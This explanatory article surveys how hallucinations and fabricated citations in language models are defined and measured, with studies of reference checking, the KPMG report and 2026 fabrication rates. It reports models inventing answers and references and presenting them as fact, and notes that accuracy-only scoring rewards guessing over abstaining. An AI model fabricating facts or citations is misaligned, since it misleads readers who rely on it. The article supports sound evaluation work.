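# How hallucinations and fabricated citations are measured in large language models

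## What a hallucination measure counts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The result usually reads well whether or not it is true. When a model states something false or made up as fact, researchers call the output a hallucination. Hallucinations have appeared in government reports, court filings and scientific papers, so anyone who relies on these models has reason to ask how often this happens.

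Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Testers put questions to a model, decide which of its outputs are wrong, and calculate their share of the total. Each step involves choices, starting with what counts as a hallucination.

### Errors, hallucinations and fabrications

A factual error is a statement that contradicts the reference answer or the best available evidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model stating that 19 European Union member states use the euro, which the annotation corrects to 20. Nineteen was correct until Croatia adopted the euro at the start of 2023, so the model may just have repeated an old text.

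A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn, and the differing answers suggest that the model did not know the date.

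In a fabrication, the model makes up the thing itself. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives another example, in which a different model had to name three important inventions of the twentieth century. It listed the airplane, the automobile and a nonexistent "chromoflare device", supposedly a component of electronic displays.

These terms overlap. A fabrication that a model presents as fact is also a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of error (a misspelling, for example, is an error but not a hallucination). Errors that a model states without confidence are harder to classify. A model that gives a wrong date after "I am not sure, but maybe" has made a factual error but has also warned the reader.

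Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40 percent, the word covered any factual error, however hesitant. Another 35 percent reserved it for confident or plausible errors, 21 percent used it for output that strays from a supplied document, and 4 percent used it for output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues would limit the term to confident errors, because these give readers no cue to check them. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

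### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user or the system has supplied. An answer can have one without the other. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be factual but not faithful, and "Mars" would be the reverse.

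The appropriate test depends on how the model is being used. A summary of a contract should reflect what the contract says, including its mistakes, while an answer to a medical question asked without a document should be true. Specialists may also disagree about the same answer. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and a model that, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call this a hallucination, while a specialist in open-ended question answering might not. They propose that each test name its reference "world" (a document, a database or the real world) and state which source prevails when sources conflict. This makes the choice of world explicit to readers but doesn't determine which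 one a test should use.

"Hallucination" originally referred to failures of faithfulness. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still treated faithfulness as its opposite. Questions to chatbots often come with no source document, and the meaning widened. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the term to both factual failures and failures of faithfulness. It divided factual failures into contradictions of known facts, such as the euro count, and fabrications that nobody can verify, such as the chromoflare device.

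Bang and colleagues object to this widening. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent either with the text in the prompt ("intrinsic") or with the model's training data ("extrinsic"). Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. Their objection is partly practical, because the two problems need different fixes. Training a model to decline when unsure reduces fabrication but does not add knowledge, while giving it access to up-to-date documents does.

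The narrower definition has drawbacks. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw their questions from Wikipedia and assume that developers trained on it. Their definition also doesn't count a falsehood as a hallucination if the model is repeating it from its training data, even though it still misleads the user. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, instead takes its reference answers from authoritative sources. That standard is more useful for someone choosing a model to answer factual questions.

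### Five choices behind a published rate

After defining hallucination, testers must still choose the prompts, the unit to count, the possible verdicts, the denominator and the grader.

Prompts determine how hard the questions are and how strongly they encourage a guess. Jackson and colleagues give models no search tools, filter their questions until only an expert would be likely to know the answers, and instruct the model to answer only if confident. Error rates on such questions are a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday ones. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing by putting each question to models in 30 paraphrases and under varied instructions. Some wrong answers became right when the wording changed, even though the new wording added no information. A test that asks each question only once cannot detect this. About ten paraphrases were enough for stable results.

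A hallucination measure may count whole answers, single claims, citations or documents. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, but the remark about the novels is true. The error rate is therefore 100% if the measure counts answers and 50% if it counts claims.

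Counting hallucinations by larger units hides more detail. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out legal tasks, includes a frequency measure that counts a run with ten kinds of hallucination the same as a run with one. It therefore also includes a density measure, which divides the number of kinds that occurred by the number that could have. The choice of unit can also change the size of the result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They estimated that non-existent works made up between 0.21 and 1.91 percent of references in August 2025, depending on the archive. Over the years they studied, the share of papers with at least one such reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points. The count by paper is more useful to an editor estimating how many manuscripts need checking.

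Verdicts are the labels a grader can give an answer. Jackson and colleagues use four. Their example is the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With only "right" and "wrong" available, a grader would have to mark the rounded figure and the admission of uncertainty each as one or the other.

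Measures also differ in how they treat claims that nobody can verify. Bang and colleagues count an unverifiable reply to a short question as a hallucination, because they wrote each question to have an answer. Liu and colleagues would mark an unverifiable claim as unknown and leave it out of the count. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that under a strict faithfulness rule, even a true detail is labeled a hallucination if it is missing from the reference text.

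The denominator is the number that testers divide the number of errors by. For example, a model asked ten questions might answer four correctly, answer three wrongly and abstain on three, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know.

- Wrong answers divided by all ten questions: 3/10, or 30 percent.
- Wrong answers divided by the seven questions that the model attempted: 3/7, or about 43 percent.

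Bang and colleagues divide by the number of attempts. Jackson and colleagues divide by the number of responses that were not correct, which would give 3/6, or 50 percent, for these ten answers.

Changing the denominator can also reverse the ranking of two models. Bang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both from 2024, on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. The Llama model declined 83 percent of the questions and was wrong on 48 percent of those it attempted. GPT-4o declined 4 percent and was wrong on 45 percent of its attempts, which makes it slightly better by that measure. But the Llama model answered only about 8 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with about 43 percent for GPT-4o. Neither measure shows the share of all questions answered correctly, which was 53 percent for GPT-4o and 9 percent for the Llama model.

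The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well language models attribute academic papers to their authors, compared three hallucination rates across 9,108 papers. The rates correlated at above 0.98 and ranked the papers in nearly the same order. This is weak evidence that they would also rank models alike when the models differ as much in how readily they decline to answer as GPT-4o and the small Llama did.

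The last part of the measure is the grader, the person, program or language model that decides whether an output is correct. Testers often use a language model when they have thousands of answers to grade. Bang and colleagues used a larger Llama model and found its judgements of correctness accurate in 95.56 percent of the cases they checked. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human grading better than the alternatives they tried. A grader that errs 4 or 5 times in 100 is accurate enough to distinguish two models that differ by 40 points, but poorly suited to detecting a difference of 2 points.

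### Why citations attract measurement

Fabricated publications are among the easiest hallucinations to check. Zhao and colleagues write that "a cited reference exists or it does not," and a real work can normally be found in catalogues and databases. Each citation is also a separate item, so testers don't have to decide where one unit ends and the next begins.

Ordinary prose is much harder to check. A tester has to identify the claims in it, find evidence for each and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Many claims are too vague for that. "Researchers regard the treatment as promising" may be true of some researchers and false of others, and a tester can't settle it by consulting a catalogue. Hedged claims are also difficult to score. Liu and colleagues would not score "X is likely true" unless the model gave a numerical likelihood.

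A reference that a search fails to find may still be real. Databases miss some journals, especially those in languages other than English, and authors garbled references long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore count only the untraceable references above the level seen before language models came into wide use. Confirming that a work exists also doesn't show that it supports the sentence that cites it.

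We also can't infer much about a model's other statements from a low rate of invented references. Zhao and colleagues suspect that science, with its indexes and editorial review, is close to a best case and that less orderly fields fare worse. That is plausible, but their data come only from scientific papers.

### Inventing an answer instead of declining

Measures of hallucination are meant to capture a model's disposition to make up answers when it lacks the knowledge, not just to count wrong answers as an ordinary exam does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained or asked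 for context. Making up an expansion for an obscure abbreviation is a more serious fault in an assistant than not knowing it, but plain accuracy does not distinguish the two, because it gives no more credit for abstaining than for inventing an answer.

A wrong answer does not prove ignorance, however. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this slip a "semantic illusion", and Kim and colleagues use the term for a model's wrong answer that an equivalent wording of the question corrects. They call an error "confabulation" if no wording they try produces either the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. Only confabulation comes close to making up an answer out of ignorance, and even then the ignorance is inferred, since another paraphrase might have produced the right answer. A rate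 that combines both kinds of error will overstate how often a model makes things up because it lacks knowledge.

This tendency also changes with the instructions. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat hallucination as a property of the test set-up, including the input, the evidence and the unit, rather than of the model alone. Experiments by Kalai and colleagues support this view. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained. Once the prompts stated how the scoring would treat errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

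## When a citation counts as fabricated

A checker first asks whether the cited work exists, and classifies the citation as fabricated if it does not. If the work is real, the checker compares it with the reference. The citation is flawed if the reference gets details wrong, such as an author, the year or the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers and preprint archives assign to a work). The checker then asks whether the work supports the claim attached to it, and classifies the citation as unsupported if it does not. A citation can be both flawed and unsupported.

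*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a report for the journal *Nature*, describes a borderline case. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that the garbled reference came from a language model's suggestion and that the team had added it inadvertently while drafting. In March the dental journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint.

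Cabanac immediately suspected a hallucination. Under the definitions above, the citation is flawed rather than fabricated, because the preprint exists and he could still identify it from what remained of its title. If the title had been altered further, nobody could have identified the work.

A catalogue can help with the first two questions, but the third requires someone to read the work. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, likewise distinguishes "ghost" references, references with minor errors, and real papers that do not support the claim. The difference matters to authors because, Tay reports, the preprint archive arXiv may now bar them for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a language model's output, and its examples include hallucinated references. He does not think a slightly wrong publication year makes a reference a ghost.

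### How an existence test works

Large studies automate most of the search for missing works. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Before searching, their software uses a program called GROBID to split each reference into authors, title, venue and year. But this step can miss references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, tried GROBID on papers in computational linguistics and found that it sometimes picked up only about 10 of a paper's 50 references. They now use another program to locate the reference list first.

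Xu and colleagues' software then searches for the work in its own store of earlier results, the computer-science bibliography DBLP, Google Scholar and finally the open web. If all of these searches fail, a language model rereads the reference in case a splitting error spoiled the query, and the search restarts.

Next comes the comparison between the reference and the closest record. Sakai and colleagues measure how similar two titles are with the formula

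similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. "Deep leaning" differs from "Deep learning" by one character out of 13, so the similarity is about 0.92. Both teams set the threshold at 0.9, which lets this misprint through. Xu and colleagues tested the threshold on real papers' references, of which only 0.4 percent scored 0.9 or lower. Among references that language models had generated, 50.3 percent did.

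The score can also include the authors and year. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) gives the title 60 points out of 100, the authors 20 and the year 20. A reference that scores at least 80 is "confirmed", one between 65 and 79 is "probable", and anything lower is hallucinated. A reference with the right title and year therefore passes with 80 points even if its authors are entirely wrong. If the title shares no words with the real one, the reference fails, because the right authors and year add up to only 40. The DOI earns no points, so an invented DOI doesn't lower the score.

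People then check the references that the software could not match. Reporters at *Nature* did this for the 100 publications that a screening tool had rated most suspicious in a sample of more than 4,000. They followed the link or DOI, searched the web, and looked through the named journal's archive, and they could record the result as "unable to check". Naddaf and Quill report that 65 of the 100 publications contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and the other 13 remained unclear.

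Sixteen research assistants spent about a month on the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, checking each at least twice. They found that 1,301 pointed to real scholarly works and 490 to websites, blogs or other non-academic sources. Another 136 cited real works but had wrong details. They could not trace the remaining 603 "ghost citations".

### Why a failed search proves less than a successful one

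One reliable record is enough to show that a work exists, but a failed search does not prove that the work does not exist, because the databases may not hold it or the software may have misread the reference.

A failed search is also stronger evidence of fabrication when invented references are common in the material. Xu and colleagues' software failed to match 1,301 real works, about 6 in every 10,000 references it checked. Although that error rate is low, these works outnumber the 603 ghosts by about two to one, because nearly all references in published papers are real. The software's failed matches are much more reliable for references that language models generate on request. It could not match about half of those, and when the team rechecked 400 of the unmatched references by hand, it agreed with the software on 392.

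A missing work is more suspicious if it should be easy to find. Xu and colleagues checked a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference on operating systems, and found no such paper in the complete proceedings. Because a conference has a finite list of papers, this is close to proof that the conference paper does not exist. Working papers and internal reports have no comparable list to check.

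A search can also return a match that comes only from other papers repeating a faulty reference. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in reference lists. One such entry, for a 2018 article on detecting hardware tampering, listed several citing papers, but the article's text was not available anywhere, and its volume and page numbers did not fit the journal. Xu and colleagues counted it as a ghost, although they suspect that the citing authors may have used an internal or restricted document. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, therefore instruct their checking program to reject a match if the only evidence is another bibliography that repeats the reference.

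### Six hard cases

A preprint may later appear in a journal under another title, and a comparison of titles can then miss it even though the work exists. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service, which flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real, and the most common problem was a title from a different version of the same study. Shared authors or a shared DOI can show that two versions belong to the same study. Shi and colleagues accept a change of venue and a gap of up to two years between preprint and publication, but not a changed word in the title, so a reference with the old title passes only if a search still finds a record with that title.

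Translated titles cause a similar problem. An English translation of a German title has few characters in the same order as the original, so its similarity will usually fall far below 0.9. Shi and colleagues' matching rules allow for different spellings of transliterated names but not for translated titles. A person can still find the article through its authors, journal, volume and pages, and the citation isn't flawed if the translation is faithful. Some of the 13 publications that *Nature*'s reporters could not settle cited articles in non-English regional journals.

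A dead web link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checks each dead link against the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A link counts as stale if the archive has a copy, and as hallucinated otherwise. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated once the page goes offline. This error raises the reported hallucination rates, although the paper describes them as lower bounds. A dead link matters less if the reference names an article that a reader can find elsewhere.

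Books are harder to trace than articles in the large scholarly databases. Naser's program searches three of them (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar), and no one reviews every failed search, so it would count a book missing from all three as hallucinated. Sakai and colleagues largely avoid the problem by checking only references that mention arXiv or their own field's conferences, for which nearly complete lists exist, so their count provides little information about books. A checker who finds no record of a book should consult library catalogues and the publisher's list before calling it fabricated, and record it as unresolved if those are unavailable.

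A citation that pairs a real author with an invented title is fabricated. Naddaf and Quill examine one that a language model produced in a 2025 study. The cited article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", does not exist, but many of the citation's details are real or plausible. It names three psychologists who have published together, the first of whom studies single-session treatments. The journal is real, the volume fits the year, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, the company that supplied *Nature*'s screening tool, calls references assembled from real parts "Frankenstein" citations.

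In the reverse case, a citation has a real title but an invented DOI. The work exists and a reader can find it by title, so the citation is flawed rather than fabricated. This error is probably common, since *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that in earlier studies the title was consistently the most accurate part of references to real works and the DOI the least.

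### The KPMG citations

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service with 45 citations. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, examined all of them. According to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 appeared to refer to a real source but had reworded titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague to match with confidence. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that KPMG took the report down from several websites.

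"Accurately" is too strong a word here, because GPTZero notes a wrong author or year for three of the five in its own table. It labels 16 of the 28 as hallucinations and the other 12 as "unsure". A typical hallucination in the table is a reference to "Laura: In-Car Experience with ChatGPT" from the carmaker Škoda. The original is probably a press item headed "Škoda's voice assistant Laura now enhanced with ChatGPT capabilities".

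GPTZero argues that such a reference is a hallucination even though the source exists. Forty of the 45 titles were wrong, often in the same way, and some references listed the subject of an article as its author. A person compiling a list by hand would be unlikely to make these errors so consistently, but language models often do. GPTZero objects to calling them "formatting issues" because a program made up parts of the reference. It calls such references "vibe citations", which it defines as citations that probably resulted from generative AI. The definition excludes spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person could plausibly make.

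The argument against counting inaccurate citations as fabricated is that many still lead readers to the source, which is a citation's purpose. People also reword titles. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 conference paper that cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" with the right authors and venue, but the actual title is much longer and spells out the abbreviations. The conference paper appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, so a person probably changed the title. Under GPTZero's definition, whether the same wrong title counts as fabricated could depend on whether the checker thinks a person or a model wrote it.

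The 40 wrong titles are good evidence that KPMG's list came from a language model, but they don't show that the sources are missing. GPTZero lists a possible original for every citation. By the definitions used here, 28 of the citations are flawed and 12 are unresolved, and GPTZero has not shown that any of the 45 are fabricated. GPTZero sells citation checks, so it has a commercial interest in a broad definition of fabrication, but it published its verdict on each citation, so readers can apply a narrower one.

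GPTZero also checked whether the sources supported KPMG's claims. It could match 33 citations to a source. The source supported the claim in 12 cases, partly supported it in 7 and did not support it in 14. In one of those 14, KPMG's report cited a 2019 press release from the Japanese railway company JR East as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the press release does not mention AI. Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations had wrong details but still led to a source that supported the claim, while two of the five accurate ones led to a source that did not.

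### How studies from 2026 define the term

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, uses one of the narrowest definitions. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no valid record of the work and the reference contains verifiably made-up details. An untraceable book without such details would not count, but Xu and colleagues would call it a ghost citation because they require only that the work be untraceable.

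Sakai and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if they can find no corresponding paper, or if the closest paper differs in at least two important details, such as the title and the venue. Requiring two excludes isolated errors, which may be an author's mistake, while still catching references assembled from several sources.

Shi and colleagues are stricter. They mark each of five fields (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year) 1 if it is consistent with the record and 0 if it is not, then multiply the marks, so a single 0 makes the citation "fake". They do not penalise missing page numbers or differences in capitalisation.

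Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, also count a citation as hallucinated if one detail is wrong, but they object to sorting every reference into real or fake. They add a class called "potential" for cases such as an author's nickname, a blog post outside the scholarly databases, or a minor detail that no public source records. Their system also identifies the faulty part of a hallucinated citation, so an editor can decide whether to ask for a correction, such as a different year, or reject the reference.

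The table applies each definition as written to three cases. "Yes" means the citation would count as hallucinated or, for Xu and colleagues, as a ghost.

| Study | Untraceable book, no detail provably false | Real title and authors, invented DOI | Cabanac's preprint, with altered title, wrong journal and wrong DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing Our Foundations* | No | No | Probably not |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
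| Sakai and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counting real references that contain errors as hallucinated can more than double a published rate. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o produced 176 references for literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20 percent were fabricated, and 45 percent of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. Counting both groups gives a rate of about 56 percent.

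Some studies apply a different rule from the one they state. Shi and colleagues define an invented DOI as a hallucination, but the instructions they publish for their judging model list only the title, authors, venue and year, so a reference with an invented DOI could pass. When Xu and colleagues examine published papers, they separate references with wrong details from references to works that do not exist, and people reviewed every flagged reference. When they test language models, they count every reference that their software cannot match as fabricated, including real papers with heavily reworded titles.

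## How often models fabricate citations

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports one of the first large counts of fabricated citations. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short literature reviews on 42 subjects typical of first-year university assignments, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for each of the 636 cited works in library catalogues, search engines and publishers' websites, and counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched the reference.

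GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent of its 414. Among the references to real works, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong year or volume number. Overall, about 26 percent of GPT-3.5's references (101/222 × 0.57) and about 62 percent of GPT-4's (340/414 × 0.76) were real and free of such errors.

GPT-4 fabricated 8 percent of the books it cited, 18 percent of the articles and 70 percent of the book chapters, although it cited only 23 chapters. Both models are long out of date, but researchers still quote their overall fabrication rates of 55 and 18 percent as a baseline.

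### Studies published in 2026

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, on 40 areas of computer science. They told each model to return exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed format, with no other text. The models returned 331,809 usable references, and the team's software could not match 50.3 percent of them to a real work. The unmatched share ranged from 14.23 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 51 percent for GPT-5 and 59 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

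These percentages exclude answers that broke the required format. More than half of the answers from a ByteDance model did so, and its 79 percent rate describes only the rest. Xu and colleagues present their figures as a controlled baseline, not as an estimate of how often models fabricate citations when people use them to draft papers.

Naser tested ten models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones from each company, on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. Naser gave the models no search tools and asked them to list at least eight papers, citing only those they were confident existed. The models returned 69,557 references. The share that failed the stricter of Naser's two matching thresholds ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the looser threshold, the range was 9.3 to 23.8 percent, and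 the failure rate for all models together was 17 percent, down from 42 percent at the stricter one.

The looser figures are the better estimate of fabrication, because most references that the stricter threshold rejects are real works with flawed details. Naser had another model with web search check 75 references that passed only the looser threshold, and it judged 71 to be real. The total also appears to include answers to prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from, which would lower every model's fabrication rate.

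Rao and colleagues checked web links instead of bibliographic references. They collected the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions, and tested whether each one worked. Between 5 and 18 percent of the links failed. The team counted a failed link as hallucinated if it was also missing from the Wayback Machine, as were between 3 and 13 percent of all links. A made-up link can accompany a real article, so these figures don't measure fabricated citations as the other studies define them.

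Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, programs that search the web in many steps and then write a long report. Rao and colleagues conclude that such agents invent links more often than models that run an ordinary search, but the difference they found comes from one agent. Together, the two agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the ordinary search models. Google's agent invented 13.3 percent of its links and supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' total. OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models.

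Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how often eight models hallucinate citations to court cases. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some time between late 2023 and late 2025. They took real court filings that contained AI-generated false citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave every model the same 92 prompts. They then checked the models' case citations, over 8,000 in all, in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription service. The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 percent of their citations, the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024 hallucinated 1.23 percent, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57 percent.

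The study counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name and reference number belonged to different cases. This includes real cases cited with the wrong number, which would be flawed citations under this report's definitions. The prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so they may be harder than average. Neither point affects the comparison between models, because all eight had the same prompts and scoring rule.

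### What raises or lowers the rate

The evidence that web search reduces fabrication is mixed, though it should let a model look up a reference instead of recalling it. When Xu and colleagues turned on search, the average fabrication rate for their 13 models rose slightly, from 52.7 to 54.8 percent, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent. This is weak evidence against search because the team also told the models to reason step by step when search was on, and used an outside service that may not have offered each company's full search system.

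*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* is a better guide to current search tools because it tested models with the tools their own developers provide. It gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models searched in 97 percent of cases and fabricated only 1.8 percent of the details, such as a page range or a DOI, but they got every detail right in only 50.9 percent of references. Because the prompt named a real paper, the task tests how well a model completes a reference and gives little evidence of whether it would invent a paper.

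How a system uses its search results probably matters more than whether it can search. Tay reports that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers first and then use ordinary code, not the language model, to check every citation. General chatbots may not work this way. Four of the OpenAI models that Rao and colleagues tested with search gave dead links 5 to 9 percent of the time, and none of those links had an archived copy. If the models had copied these links from search results, a few should have led to pages that once existed.

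Models fabricate more citations on obscure subjects. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In Naser's own tests, models did best on language technology and AI, where 27 percent of references failed the stricter threshold, and worst on structural engineering, where 50 percent did. Much of the AI literature is free online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Xu and colleagues found average fabrication rates ranging from 29 percent for computational linguistics to 80 percent for digital libraries.

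A likely explanation is that a model can reproduce a reference that appeared many times in its training data but makes up details when the reference appeared rarely or never. Naser's results support this. When a model received the same request three times, 89 percent of the references it gave at least twice matched a real work, compared with 29 percent of those it gave only once.

Models also have difficulty with recent work. All ten models Naser tested failed more often when the prompt asked for recent advances (74 percent overall) than when it asked for the most influential papers (55 percent). Both rates exceed the 42 percent for the whole study, perhaps because that figure includes prompts that gave the model a list to choose from. Xu and colleagues found that the share of unmatched references rose from 28 percent for those dated 2000 to 99 percent for those dated 2025. Several of their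 models finished training before most 2025 papers appeared, and a model that invents a reference may well give it a recent date, so the 99 percent figure doesn't mean that models get that share of real 2025 papers wrong.

Search reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the BibTeX study, 92.7 percent of details were correct for famous papers, 82.0 percent for rarely cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 83 percent of the details right for the recent papers, compared with 57 percent for GPT-5 and 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

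The prompt can also lead a model to fabricate citations. Suppose a model knows six real papers on a narrow subject. If the user demands exactly ten, the model has to either break the instruction or invent four, which gives a fabrication rate of 40 percent. If the user accepts fewer, the model can list only the six real papers, and the rate is zero.

The prompt that Xu and colleagues used left no room for a shorter list, which may account for part of the high fabrication rates they report. However, models did about equally well when asked for 10, 20 or 30 references. Naser's instructions could conflict, because a model that was confident of only five papers could not both list eight and cite only those it was sure of. Models sometimes resolve such a conflict by citing fewer sources than requested. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five sources, and 12 of the 42 reviews by GPT-3.5 cited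 fewer.

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compared 36 documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims, so relaxing the requirements may have replaced one fault with another. The sample is too small to show how large either effect is. A more direct test would send a model the same requests twice, once asking for a fixed number of citations and once explicitly allowing it to return none.

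Naser also ran a control in which the models produced no citations in 3,030 answers, and concluded that requests for citations cause the fabrication. But the control prompt told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows only that they followed that instruction. It does not measure how often they would cite papers, or invent them, if the prompt did not mention sources.

### Lowering the rate by citing less

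The fabricated-citation rate is the share of a model's citations that are fabricated, so a model can lower it by leaving out its lowest-confidence references. The table shows how much this can matter for three of the models Naser tested, all given the same prompts. It uses the looser threshold.

| Model | References given | Real | Not matched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 6,519 | 1,305 | 16.7% |
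| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,224 | 331 | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 7,284 | 1,187 | 14.0% |

GPT-5-mini has the lowest fabrication rate of the ten models, but it also gave fewer than half as many real references as DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 4,916 more references than GPT-5-mini, of which 4,060 were real and 856 were fabricated. A researcher who plans to check every reference might accept the extra fabrications to get more real references, but GPT-5-mini is the better choice for someone who won't check.

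The same figures qualify the progress from GPT-4o-mini to its successor, GPT-5-mini. The number of unmatched references fell by three quarters, but the number of real ones fell by half. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the newer model to cite only when confident, which would be a sensible choice for many users. The rate alone can't distinguish that from better knowledge of the literature. (The counts include repeats, because each model answered the same prompts several times, so they overstate how many different papers a user would get.)

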